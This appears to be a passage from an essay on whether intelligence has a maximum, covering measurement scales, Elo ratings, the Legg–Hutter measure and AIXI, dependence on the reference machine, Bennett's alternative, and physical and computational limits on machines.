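| Old score, s | New score, s/(1 + s) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.99 |
| 999 | 0.999 |

The new scores rank everyone in the same order as the old ones, but they never reach 1, whereas the old scores could rise forever. So it makes no sense to ask whether intelligence itself is bounded in this respect, because the answer depends on which set of scores we use.

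Thomson's two temperature scales are a real example. In modern terms, each halving of the temperature in kelvins takes about 222 degrees off his 1848 scale, so absolute zero lies infinitely far down. On his 1854 scale it is at zero, although the cold things being measured are the same. Thomson similarly remarked in a footnote to the 1848 paper that "infinite cold" would be only 273 degrees below zero on an air thermometer.

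Whether progress appears to level off can also depend on the units. If a machine's old score rises by one each year, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, its new score rises from 0.5 to 0.67 to 0.75 to 0.8. The same machine seems to improve steadily on the old score but with diminishing returns on the new one.

But some claims hold whatever units we use. If one possible mind is more intelligent than every other, it ranks first on every scale. Christiano's argument that some program must be the best for a fixed budget doesn't depend on units either, once we have decided what counts as better. And if a machine's ability has stopped changing, its score stops changing on every scale. If its ability keeps improving forever, though, whether its score approaches a limit or grows without bound depends on the units.

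We may know a little more than the order. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* argues that the usual division between scales that give only an order and scales with equal units is too coarse. Most of us would say, for example, that the gap between a mouse and a person is bigger than the gap between two people, even if we can't say how many times bigger. This doesn't settle whether there is a limit, because if a mouse scores 1 and two people score 100 and 130, the gap between the mouse and either person is much bigger than the gap between the two people in both columns.

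To settle it, we would have to compare gaps above the human level with gaps below it. Chalmers's definition of superintelligence does this by requiring a machine to be at least as far above a human as a human is above a mouse. With the old scores, a machine could easily meet the definition, since if the mouse scores 1 and the human scores 100, the machine needs only 199. With the new scores, no machine could meet it, because the human already scores 0.99 and less than 0.01 remains above that. So the definition needs a scale on which equal gaps represent equal differences in intelligence throughout.

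### What chess ratings can and can't tell us

Chess players have a scale that goes beyond ranking. In the Elo system, the difference d between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

| Rating lead, d | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |
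| 1,200 | 0.999 |

Both columns describe the same ability. The expected score can't go above 1, since nobody can do better than win every game, but the formula sets no maximum for the rating lead.

The formula can also be tested. Every 400 points between two players' ratings multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected points to the weaker player's by ten. If Ann scores ten points for every one of Bob's, and Bob does the same against Carol, Ann should score about a hundred for every one of Carol's. To the extent that real results fit this pattern, the gaps between ratings are meaningful, as gaps between degrees are. The zero is still arbitrary, since adding 1,000 to everyone's rating wouldn't change the predictions.

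Even so, there may be a highest possible rating in chess. Suppose that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and that a grandmaster draws one game in ten against a perfect player and loses the rest. The perfect player's expected score is then 0.95, which gives a rating lead of about 510 points over the grandmaster. No player could reliably beat an opponent who always makes the best replies, so this limit comes from the game and not from the rating formula.

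Other measures of chess skill give very different impressions. In *Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist*, Blair Fix (2021) compares two people by how much computing power it took to beat them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus lost to the program Mac Hack in 1967, and the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue thirty years later. Fix estimates, from what he admits is anecdotal evidence, that beating Kasparov took about 10,000 times as much computing power. On this scale Kasparov is thousands of times better than Dreyfus, but his expected score in a game against Dreyfus still couldn't have been more than 1.

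### A measure with no ceiling

A scale for intelligence in general would have to work for brains and computers alike, as Kelvin's works for mercury and air. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes one that he calls intelligence density:

intelligence density = log<sub>2</sub> N / C

N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce, meaning outputs that don't help predict one another. C is the length in bits of a full description of the system. The simplest example is an XOR gate, a circuit element that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two possible outputs and takes about four bits to describe, so its density is 1/4.

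Kang-Sin Choi's main example is multiplication. A child who has memorised the times table up to 9 × 9 has 81 answers, which take about 567 bits to store, so the density is about 0.011. If the child also learns the rules for carrying digits, which add roughly 100 bits, they can multiply numbers of any length. The density is then about 0.1 for ten-digit numbers and 1.0 for hundred-digit numbers, and it keeps rising as the numbers get longer. Memorising larger tables would lower the density, because storage grows much faster than the logarithm of the number of answers. Choi says a system *knows* a subject if its density grows without limit in this way.

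This is a good way to separate knowing a method from memorising answers, whatever the system is made of. But the formula is weaker evidence that intelligence is unlimited than it seems. The child who goes from ten-digit to hundred-digit problems uses the same method and is no cleverer. The density rises only because we have asked about a larger set of problems.

The absence of a ceiling also depends on treating outputs as either independent or not. Choi considers a refinement in which independence comes in degrees. All the products of hundred-digit numbers would then count as recombinations of about a hundred basic facts, and the density of any fixed method would stay bounded however long the numbers get. He leaves this version to future work, but under it a small change in the definition would restore the ceiling.

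This measure has other problems as a scale of intelligence. Choi says an XOR gate has a higher density than a human brain on a fixed set of problems, because the brain has so much redundant wiring. He compares this with a small flame, which is hotter than a large room but contains less heat. The measure also doesn't depend on whether the outputs are correct. Nobody has yet calculated it exactly for a large language model, since it is hard to count the model's independent outputs. The Legg–Hutter measure does depend on success, and it has a maximum by definition.

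### Is intelligence one quantity at all?

So far we have assumed that minds can be put in a single order. Kelly denies this, since he thinks intelligence has many dimensions. If he is right, there might be no single top even if every dimension has one. The best possible mathematician and the best possible negotiator could be different minds, with no way to rank them by overall intelligence.

There is some evidence of this kind of separation among people. In 1927 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that mental abilities correlate less strongly among people with high *g* than among people with low *g*, an idea psychologists now call Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Similarly, a sprinter and a marathon runner are both much fitter than average, but knowing that someone is world-class at one event doesn't help much in predicting how they would do at the other.

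*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* reports on 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, whom researchers divided into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test. On seven other tests, a single common component accounted for 43.6 per cent of the variation among the low scorers but only 36.2 per cent among the high scorers. Dividing the children by their scores in other subjects gave similar differences.

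The wider evidence is mixed. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, combined 408 studies from over a century. According to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, their analysis supported the law overall, but only a little more than half of the studies directly confirmed it. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, found the expected pattern in British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

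The pattern might also arise because some people take the tests while ill or poorly motivated, which lowers all their scores together. Sorjonen and Melin (2020) showed in a simulation that this can produce the pattern, in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*. A test ceiling could have a similar effect, because the most able people would all score near full marks, which would hide the differences between them.

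If the law is real, it only slightly weakens the case for a single top, because the common component was smaller among the Irish high scorers but still substantial. Extending the trend to minds well beyond any human would be rash, and the data don't show how abilities correlate in machines.

Fix goes further and argues that general intelligence can't be measured objectively. He thinks of intelligence as computation, and points out that we can always invent another problem to compute, just as we can always make a sentence longer by adding "and then", so any test must leave some tasks out. This is a good objection to a definitive test, but an endless list of tasks doesn't imply that intelligence has no upper limit. If the first task counts for half the marks, the second for a quarter, the third for an eighth and so on, the total can never exceed full marks, however many tasks we add.

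He also argues that how much people seem to differ depends on the choice of tasks. If ability at each task were unrelated to ability at every other, averaging 10,000 tasks would shrink the differences between people to about a hundredth of their size on one task. Fix accepts that this is unrealistic, because abilities tend to go together. If every pair of tasks had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the differences would never shrink below about 55 per cent of their size on one task, however many tasks we added.

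Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept, on the website for their book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, that intelligence isn't a single quantity. But the same is true of animal intelligence, and humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that machines could get similarly far ahead of humans.

Suppose one student gets 70 in maths and 60 in French, and another gets 50 and 40. The first is ahead however we weight the subjects. If the second gets 50 and 90 instead, they are ahead when the subjects count equally but behind when maths counts three times as much. So when there are several dimensions, some comparisons depend on how we weight them, but not those where one side is better at everything. Humans can be roughly in that position relative to chimpanzees even if chimpanzees are better at some mental tasks, as long as those tasks matter little for what we want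 to compare.

So the chimpanzee comparison supports Felten's reply to Kelly, that the many dimensions of intelligence don't rule out superintelligence. It doesn't show that there is as much room above us as between us and chimpanzees.

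## Does mathematics define a most intelligent agent?

Once we decide how much each task counts, we can give every mind a single score, even if different minds are good at different things. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) does this for every task that a computer could simulate, and the agent AIXI gets the highest possible score. This is probably the most precise version of the claim that intelligence has a maximum.

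### The measure, term by term

In Legg and Hutter's framework, each time an agent acts, its environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, problem or test can take this form.

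They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V can't exceed 1 either.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a string of a trillion random digits almost certainly has high complexity. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a complexity of 11 bits has a weight of 1/2,048. The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would add up to infinity.

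Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. Both answers fit the evidence, but only the simpler one is correct on an IQ test.

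Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of one, two and three bits. Here is how one agent might score:

| Environment | Weight | Agent's reward | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Total | 0.875 | | 0.7625 |

The agent scores 0.7625. The highest possible score is 0.875, for full reward in all three environments. The real measure has infinitely many weights, but they add up to no more than 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

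If the rules of chess took 1,000 bits to describe, chess would have a weight of less than one part in 10<sup>300</sup>, and playing it perfectly would add almost nothing to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic agent that records the reward from each action and usually repeats the best one. The basic agent scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess. Legg and Hutter don't know how humans would score. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and Legg and Hutter say people might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms.

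### The agent with the highest score

AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and assigns simpler hypotheses a higher probability. After each observation, it drops the hypotheses that don't fit and raises the probability of those that predicted the observation well. It then calculates how much reward each possible plan would bring under the remaining hypotheses, and takes the first step of the best plan.

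Suppose each of the three environments lasts two rounds, the agent presses left or right in each round, and each correct press earns 0.5.

| Environment | Weight | Correct first press | Correct second press |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | Left | Left |
| B | 1/4 | Right | Right |
| C | 1/8 | Right | Left |

An agent that knew where it was could earn full reward everywhere and score 0.875, but AIXI has to find out where it is. It presses left first, because A has more weight than B and C together. If the press earns 0.5, AIXI must be in A, so it presses left again. If the press earns nothing, AIXI is not in A, and B is twice as likely as C, so it presses right. AIXI therefore earns 1 in A, 0.5 in B and nothing in C, which gives a score of 0.625. No strategy does better, and the best one that starts by pressing right scores 0.5625.

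So the most intelligent agent doesn't do best everywhere. An agent that always pressed right and then left would earn full reward in C, where AIXI earns nothing. Legg and Hutter make the same point with a story about a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. Saying yes wins the note and saying no loses it, so after a few rounds any intelligent player says yes every time. But the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive, but we wouldn't call that player more intelligent.

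AIXI also needs no separate rule about when to explore. Trying an unfamiliar action is worthwhile if the agent is likely to learn something that brings more reward later, and AIXI's calculation already includes this.

AIXI is the most intelligent agent under this measure by construction. It maximises expected reward using the weights 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, and the measure scores agents by their expected reward using the same weights. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. How much AIXI's top score tells us about intelligence therefore depends on how well the measure defines it.

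### How much of the ceiling is built in?

Legg and Hutter capped the total reward because the ranking of two agents can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another earns 0.2 for 80 rounds as it explores and then 1 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. If they go on forever, both totals are infinite and we can't use them to rank the agents. A common solution is to make later rewards count for less, but someone then has to choose how much less, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure with nothing left to choose. So they required every environment's total reward to be at most 1.

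With rewards and weights both capped, no score can be higher than 1, whatever minds are like, so the limit on the score is not a discovery about intelligence. Critics have objected that rewards in the universe aren't capped. Legg and Hutter reply that a reward is an interpretation of what happens in the universe, not part of it, so strictly it belongs to a separate goal system, which could easily have a cap. That seems a fair defence of the measure, but it also means that the cap comes from whoever sets the goals and not from nature.

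The claim that a best agent exists is more interesting, since that agent would come first on any scale. But the cap doesn't guarantee that there is one. For example, a button might give a reward of 1 − 1/n if the agent first presses it in round n, and nothing after that. The total reward never exceeds 1, but no strategy is best, because whenever the agent presses, it would have done better to wait another round, and if it waits forever it gets nothing. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) avoids such cases by making later rounds count for less, so that waiting is eventually no longer worthwhile, and by allowing only finitely many actions and observations. An optimal strategy then exists in every environment. So even the existence of a most intelligent agent depends partly on technical choices.

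### Could a computer reach the top?

Hutter compares AIXI to perfect chess, a ceiling that real programs can only approach. In a world consisting only of chess, players at that ceiling could differ only in their speed and in how much information they had. If people were not too far below a ceiling on intelligence, he says, they could record a society of much faster minds, play the recording in slow motion and follow it. He doubts that people are that close.

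AIXI is further out of reach than perfect chess, because no computer could run it even with unlimited time. It needs the complexity of every environment, which no general method can compute. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for its output, we would have to know whether any shorter program will eventually produce the same output, and no method can always tell whether a program will finish or run forever.

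Computers can get close to AIXI's score, though. Leike and Hutter show that if two agents act identically for the first few rounds, their scores can differ by no more than the later rounds' share of the total. If each round counts for half as much as the one before, two agents that agree for 20 rounds have scores within a millionth of each other. So a table of AIXI's moves for every possible history of 20 rounds would score almost as well as AIXI. With four possible observations in each round, the table would have about 370 billion entries, which would fit on ordinary disks, but nobody knows how to work them out.

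Legg and Hutter left open whether computable agents might have a lower ceiling than AIXI. Computable agents have the same ceiling if later rounds count for less, because tables of AIXI's actions for longer and longer histories come as close to its score as we like. But no computer can match AIXI exactly, so there is no best computable agent, since another can always score slightly higher. Christiano's argument that some program must be the smartest for a fixed budget still holds, but a larger budget may allow a smarter one.

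### Why a general predictor can't be simple

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, showed that no short program can learn nearly everything AIXI could. Such a program would have been a neater theory of intelligence than a table of 370 billion entries. Legg considered programs that predict the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, and gave them unlimited time, memory and data. A program counts as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

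Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, because we can build a sequence by always writing the opposite of what it predicts. Take a program that guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. It guesses 0, so we write 1. It then guesses 1, so we write 0. This gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, a simple pattern that the program gets wrong every time. A better program could predict this pattern, but the same method would produce a different sequence that defeats it. Predicting with probabilities doesn't help, because we can always write the digit that the program gives the lower probability, and it will do no better than tossing a coin.

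To produce the awkward sequence, a computer only has to run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. Legg uses this to prove that a program that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits. He also shows that little more than n bits is enough. For n = 1,000, about 1,021 bits plus a fixed overhead will do.

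This bound on intelligence is conditional, since the range of patterns a program is certain to learn depends on the program's length. It doesn't limit which individual patterns a program can learn. For example, a program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated the beginning.

Legg points out that the same results apply to agents, because an agent has to predict which of its actions will bring rewards. So a computable agent that can cope with a very wide range of environments must be complicated, and no computable agent can cope with all of them.

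He also proves that, beyond some level of complexity, nobody can prove that any particular program has this general ability. If such a proof existed, a short program could go through all possible proofs in order until it found one, then print the predictor the proof was about. That program would be a short description of the predictor, but we have just seen that a predictor this general can't have one. Legg estimates that the barrier comes at about n = 1,000. Very general predictors exist beyond it, but people would have to look for them by experiment and could never be certain they had found one.

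It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because the sequences that only a complex program can learn take an extremely long time to produce. Legg shows that one fairly short program can learn every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps to compute, at least from some point on. Little in nature seems likely to be harder to compute than that. But this program is itself far too slow to use. To predict the 101st digit, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for about 10<sup>30</sup> steps each, or more than 10<sup>60</sup> steps in all. For real machines, then, lack of computing time is probably a more serious obstacle than the one in Legg's theorem.

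### The best agent depends on the programming language

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length depends on the programming language, which is set by the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the program. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, because we can put a translator of that length in front of any program written for the old machine.

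A poor choice of machine does little harm in pure prediction, since it leads only to a limited number of extra mistakes. But an agent that has to act may never recover from it. Suppose a different language made B the simplest of our three environments and A the most complex, so that A's weight was 1/8, B's 1/2 and C's 1/4. The best strategy would then be to press right first, which would score 0.6875. AIXI's old strategy of pressing left first would score only 0.375.

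Leike and Hutter show how bad this can get. They take any computable way of behaving, however foolish, and construct an environment that works normally as long as the agent behaves that way. If the agent ever does anything else, it goes to "hell", where it never gets any reward again. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a lot of weight. With one such choice, AIXI starts out about 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to hell. The expected reward for disobeying is then at most 0.0099, so AIXI obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. It never finds out that hell does not exist, because an agent that always obeys sees the same things either way.

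The same method can nearly reverse the ranking of agents. If we run AIXI with one reference machine and score it with another, its score can be as close as we like to the minimum. For any computable agent, some reference machine gives a score as close as we like to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Hutter is a co-author of what may be the most damaging criticism of his own measure, although he and Legg partly anticipated it in 2007. They acknowledged that changing the machine could change the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. We would need to say which machines are natural to have a principled reason for excluding contrived ones that threaten agents with hell, and Leike and Hutter report that nobody has managed this. They also say that giving AIXI an extra drive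 to explore would reduce the problem, since it would sometimes test the threat. That still wouldn't tell us which machine to use when we score the agent.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify giving simple environments more weight. The principle may be good advice for choosing between explanations, but it doesn't follow that an agent which does well in simple worlds and badly in complicated ones is more intelligent than an agent with the opposite strengths.

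For each choice of weights, there is still a highest possible score and, given the technical conditions, an agent that achieves it. But different choices rank different agents highest, so the mathematics doesn't define a single most intelligent agent.

### Bennett's alternative

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, thinks the problem applies to much more than AIXI. What a program does depends on the machine that interprets it, so we can't say how intelligent a program is without considering the machine. He compares people who try to do so with Descartes, who thought the mind was a separate substance that controlled the body through the pineal gland.

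Bennett therefore describes a mind as part of its environment. Each mind works within what he calls an abstraction layer, roughly the set of things that its body or computer can register and express. For example, a thermostat that registers only "too cold" and "warm enough" can't learn a rule about humidity, however good the rest of its design is. So any limit on how well a system can learn is relative to its abstraction layer.

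Within a layer, Bennett takes intelligence to be the ability to generalise from few examples. He argues that the best way to do this is to choose the *weakest* rule that fits the examples, the one that rules out the least. A child who gets told off for touching a hot stove could conclude that hot stoves are forbidden, or that everything in the kitchen is. Both rules fit, but the first is weaker. Weakness depends on what a rule permits, not on how we write it, so the choice of programming language doesn't matter.

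Bennett's upper bound follows from this. For any task, the most intelligent combination pairs the abstraction layer that allows the weakest correct rules with the weakest correct rule in that layer. A layer that could express every possible fact about the environment would reach the bound. Bennett says no real system can reach it, because everything we can build has a finite vocabulary, and too large a vocabulary might make tasks impossibly hard to compute.

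This deals with the reference machine, but the proof that weak rules generalise best relies on another strong assumption, that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett defends it by arguing that the environment does not favour some goals over others. But the tasks a real learner faces are not a random selection from everything its body could express. People need to find food and understand one another far more often than they need to do most of the things they could describe. If some tasks are much more common than others, a stronger rule might do better.

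Bennett also concludes that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than people have supposed. He may be right that a machine's body restricts what it can learn, but his proof does not show how large the restriction is for any real machine. The limit could be below human intelligence or far above it.

### AIXI as the end of a scale

Despite these objections, AIXI is still used as a reference point. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include both Legg and Hutter, treat intelligence as a continuum with three landmarks:

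- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** performs about as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI)** outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every field. As a rough standard, the report suggests tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.
- **Universal AI**, which the report identifies with AIXI, is the endpoint. Stronger and stronger systems can approach it from below but never reach it.

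The paper says that the Legg–Hutter score isn't meant literally, but as a way to explain what intelligence would tend towards if we tested it on wider and wider sets of tasks. On a narrow set, a specialised system could beat AIXI. But as the set grows to include everything computable, AIXI eventually wins, provided both have learned from the same data.

The report also describes AIXI's weaknesses as a model of real machines. AIXI assumes that its environment is computable, but AIXI itself is not, so it can't consider the possibility that it is part of that environment. Real machines are part of their environment, and some of their actions affect their own hardware. The report mentions a recent extension of the theory that allows for this and for several such agents in the same environment. It also lists physical limits that apply to any real machine but not to AIXI.

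We can't infer from an endpoint like this how quickly machines could approach it. Programs that approximate AIXI are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but the report says that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing amounts of it to improve steadily. The report suggests that training a large model to predict text from the internet may be a more practical approximation, though it doesn't present the argument as conclusive. It also says AI is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least if we count large groups of AI systems working together. But its main reason is that people can copy digital systems and run them faster, which doesn't depend on AIXI.

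We also can't use the endpoint to measure how far away we are. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine. But thermodynamics does let engineers compare a real engine with a perfect one. If the real engine gets a third as much work out of its heat, it is a third of the way there. We can't do this for minds. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that the measure is only asymptotically computable, so a computer can get closer and closer to an agent's score but can't determine how close it has got.

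This is partly why Hutter can't rule out that humans are already near the top. He notes that behaviour people once called irrational often turns out to be sensible once we understand the person's aim, so we may be better at reaching our goals than we think. If so, a machine with enormous computing power but senses like ours would be more intelligent than us, though not incomprehensibly so. But humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than worms, and he knows of no good argument that the series should stop with us.

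Even if humans scored close to AIXI, machines might still be able to do far more than we can. Hutter suggests that among very intelligent agents a tiny lead in score could decide which survives or gains power, as a split second can decide a race. The weights make this quite plausible. If the rules of chess took 1,000 bits, a beginner and a perfect player who were otherwise identical would have the same score to about 300 decimal places, but the beginner would lose every game.

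## What do physics and computation rule out?

AIXI uses no energy, takes up no space and can calculate forever before its first move. A real machine is made of matter, runs on energy and has to finish in time to be useful. Physicists know roughly how much computing a given amount of energy, matter or space allows. Computer scientists have also proved that no computer, however large, can solve certain problems.

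### Energy, speed and memory

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer has to give off some heat whenever it erases a bit of information. As Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, states it, the least energy this can take is

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit, so a ten-watt light bulb uses enough energy in a second to erase about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits.

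A memory cell might hold a 0 or a 1 before we erase it, but it always holds a 0 afterwards. Erasure therefore makes the cell more orderly, and the second law of thermodynamics requires its surroundings to become more disorderly by at least as much, which they do by absorbing heat.

Landauer's limit is lower at lower temperatures. At 3 kelvins, close to the temperature of deep space, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is about a hundredth of what it is at room temperature. The limit applies only to erasing. A reversible computer, which could run each of its steps backwards, could in principle avoid most of this energy use by undoing its intermediate results instead of erasing them.

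Hans Bremermann's limit restricts how fast matter can process information. Matter contains energy, and quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given amount of energy can change from one distinguishable state to another. Bremermann put the maximum for a mass m at mc<sup>2</sup>/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, this is about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second.

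The Bekenstein bound limits memory. The most information a region can hold is proportional to its radius multiplied by the energy inside it. A kilogram of matter in a ball with a radius of ten centimetres can hold at most about 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits.

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could run if it used all the energy in its mass for computing. Using a later theorem that allows four times as many steps as Bremermann's formula, he got a maximum of about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. According to Özkural, the computer would have about 10<sup>31</sup> bits of memory. Lloyd didn't intend this as a practical design. The computer would have to contain energy equivalent to about 21 million tonnes of TNT within a litre, at hundreds of millions of degrees.

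Common estimates of the human brain's computing speed range from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. We can get these figures by assuming that a brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each passes on about ten signals per second. But nobody knows whether one signal should count as one operation. If it takes a thousand operations to reproduce what a synapse does with a signal, the estimates are a thousand times too low. If the details inside each cell matter for thinking, the error could be much larger.

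If the estimates are right, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer is at least 10<sup>34</sup> times as fast as a brain, but that doesn't mean it could be 10<sup>34</sup> times as intelligent.

### What 10<sup>34</sup> times more computing buys

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking two moves ahead, one by each player, means considering 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions, and looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million.

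Suppose a program searches like this with the computing power of a brain, and we then give it 10<sup>34</sup> times as much. Each further move multiplies the work by 35, and 35<sup>22</sup> is about 10<sup>34</sup>, so the program can look only 22 moves further ahead, or 11 by each player.

A chess program can look further ahead if it ignores lines that can't affect its choice. If one reply to a move would win the program's queen, the program doesn't need to study the other replies. With ideal pruning, the number of positions it must study falls to roughly its square root, so it could look 44 moves further. That still isn't enough to reach the end of many games, since a game of 40 moves a side has 80 moves when each player's moves are counted separately.

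The result hardly depends on the estimate for the brain. If that estimate were a million times too low, the program would have about 18 extra moves instead of 22.

This calculation understates the benefits of computing power, partly because it assumes brute-force search, which is a poor method. According to Genewein and colleagues, giving brute-force search more computing power fails in nearly all realistic problems, including chess. They say that breakthroughs come from more efficient search, such as by programs that estimate how good a position is without playing it out. If a program could reliably pick the three best moves in each position and ignore the other 32, the same extra computing power would let it look 71 moves further instead of 22.

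The number of moves a player can see ahead is also a poor measure of success. A player who sees a few moves further than an opponent can win most of their games, so 22 extra moves could affect the results enormously. We therefore can't derive a limit on intelligence from a limit on computing without knowing which methods are possible and how much their results matter.

Özkural describes a more extreme case, in which a search uses the whole universe as its computer from the Big Bang until now. He cites Lloyd's estimate that the universe may have performed no more than 10<sup>120</sup> operations in that time, which is about 2<sup>399</sup>. Even with that many operations, a search that tried every possible rule could not be sure of finding one longer than about 400 bits, the length of about 50 characters of text.

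People write longer computer programs than that every day, because they build on what they already know. Suppose a 400-bit rule has ten 40-bit parts, and we can check each part separately. Finding one part takes at most about a trillion attempts, so finding all ten takes at most about 11 trillion, or about three hours at a billion attempts per second. A combination lock is easier to open for the same reason if it clicks when each dial is right. Özkural similarly concludes that learning in stages is important.

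But if we could only ever reach a finite amount of matter and energy, and had a finite time to use it, physics would set the fixed budget that Christiano's argument assumes. There would then be a smartest machine we could ever make, though, as before, the argument doesn't show how intelligent it would be.

### Problems that no machine can solve

Some programs finish and others run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can correctly predict which will happen for every possible program. Suppose somebody claimed to have such a checker. We could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker predicts that the program will finish, the program runs forever, and if it predicts that the program will run forever, the program stops. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so the checker doesn't work for every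 program.

No amount of speed or memory lets a computer solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The logician Kurt Gödel found a related limit in mathematics in 1931. If a set of axioms is consistent and covers ordinary arithmetic, and a computer could list the axioms, then some statements about numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from them.

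But these results rule out only a method that works in every case. Anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and stops will finish. A checker could answer "finishes", "runs forever" or "don't know", and Turing's proof allows endless improvements that would make it answer "don't know" less often.

Raye's *Universal Limits on Intelligence* infers from Rice's theorem that one superintelligence could generally understand another only by simulating it. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result on the halting problem to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. It doesn't support Raye's conclusion, because it is about arbitrary programs, and the programs we care about are rarely arbitrary. Engineers already prove that some programs will never do certain things, and two superintelligences could make themselves easier to understand by using designs that simplify such proofs.

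Yampolskiy accepts that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but points out that a machine doesn't have to solve them to count as superintelligent. There are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. People can't solve the halting problem either, yet they differ greatly in how well they program.

### Problems that take too long

Other problems are solvable in principle but take far too long. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved this for generalised chess, which is chess on a board of any size with correspondingly more pieces. Any method that always works out who wins with perfect play must take exponentially more time as the board gets larger. The theorem doesn't establish how hard ordinary chess is, because ordinary chess has only one board size, and it doesn't rule out a machine that plays very well, but not perfectly, on a large board.

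Proofs like this are rare. For most problems that seem to take exponential time, nobody has proved that they must. One such problem is called 3SAT. Suppose a host has a list of possible guests and a list of conditions, each involving at most three guests, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol". The problem is to decide whether any guest list meets every condition. With 100 possible guests, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> lists to try, though checking any one of them takes only a moment.

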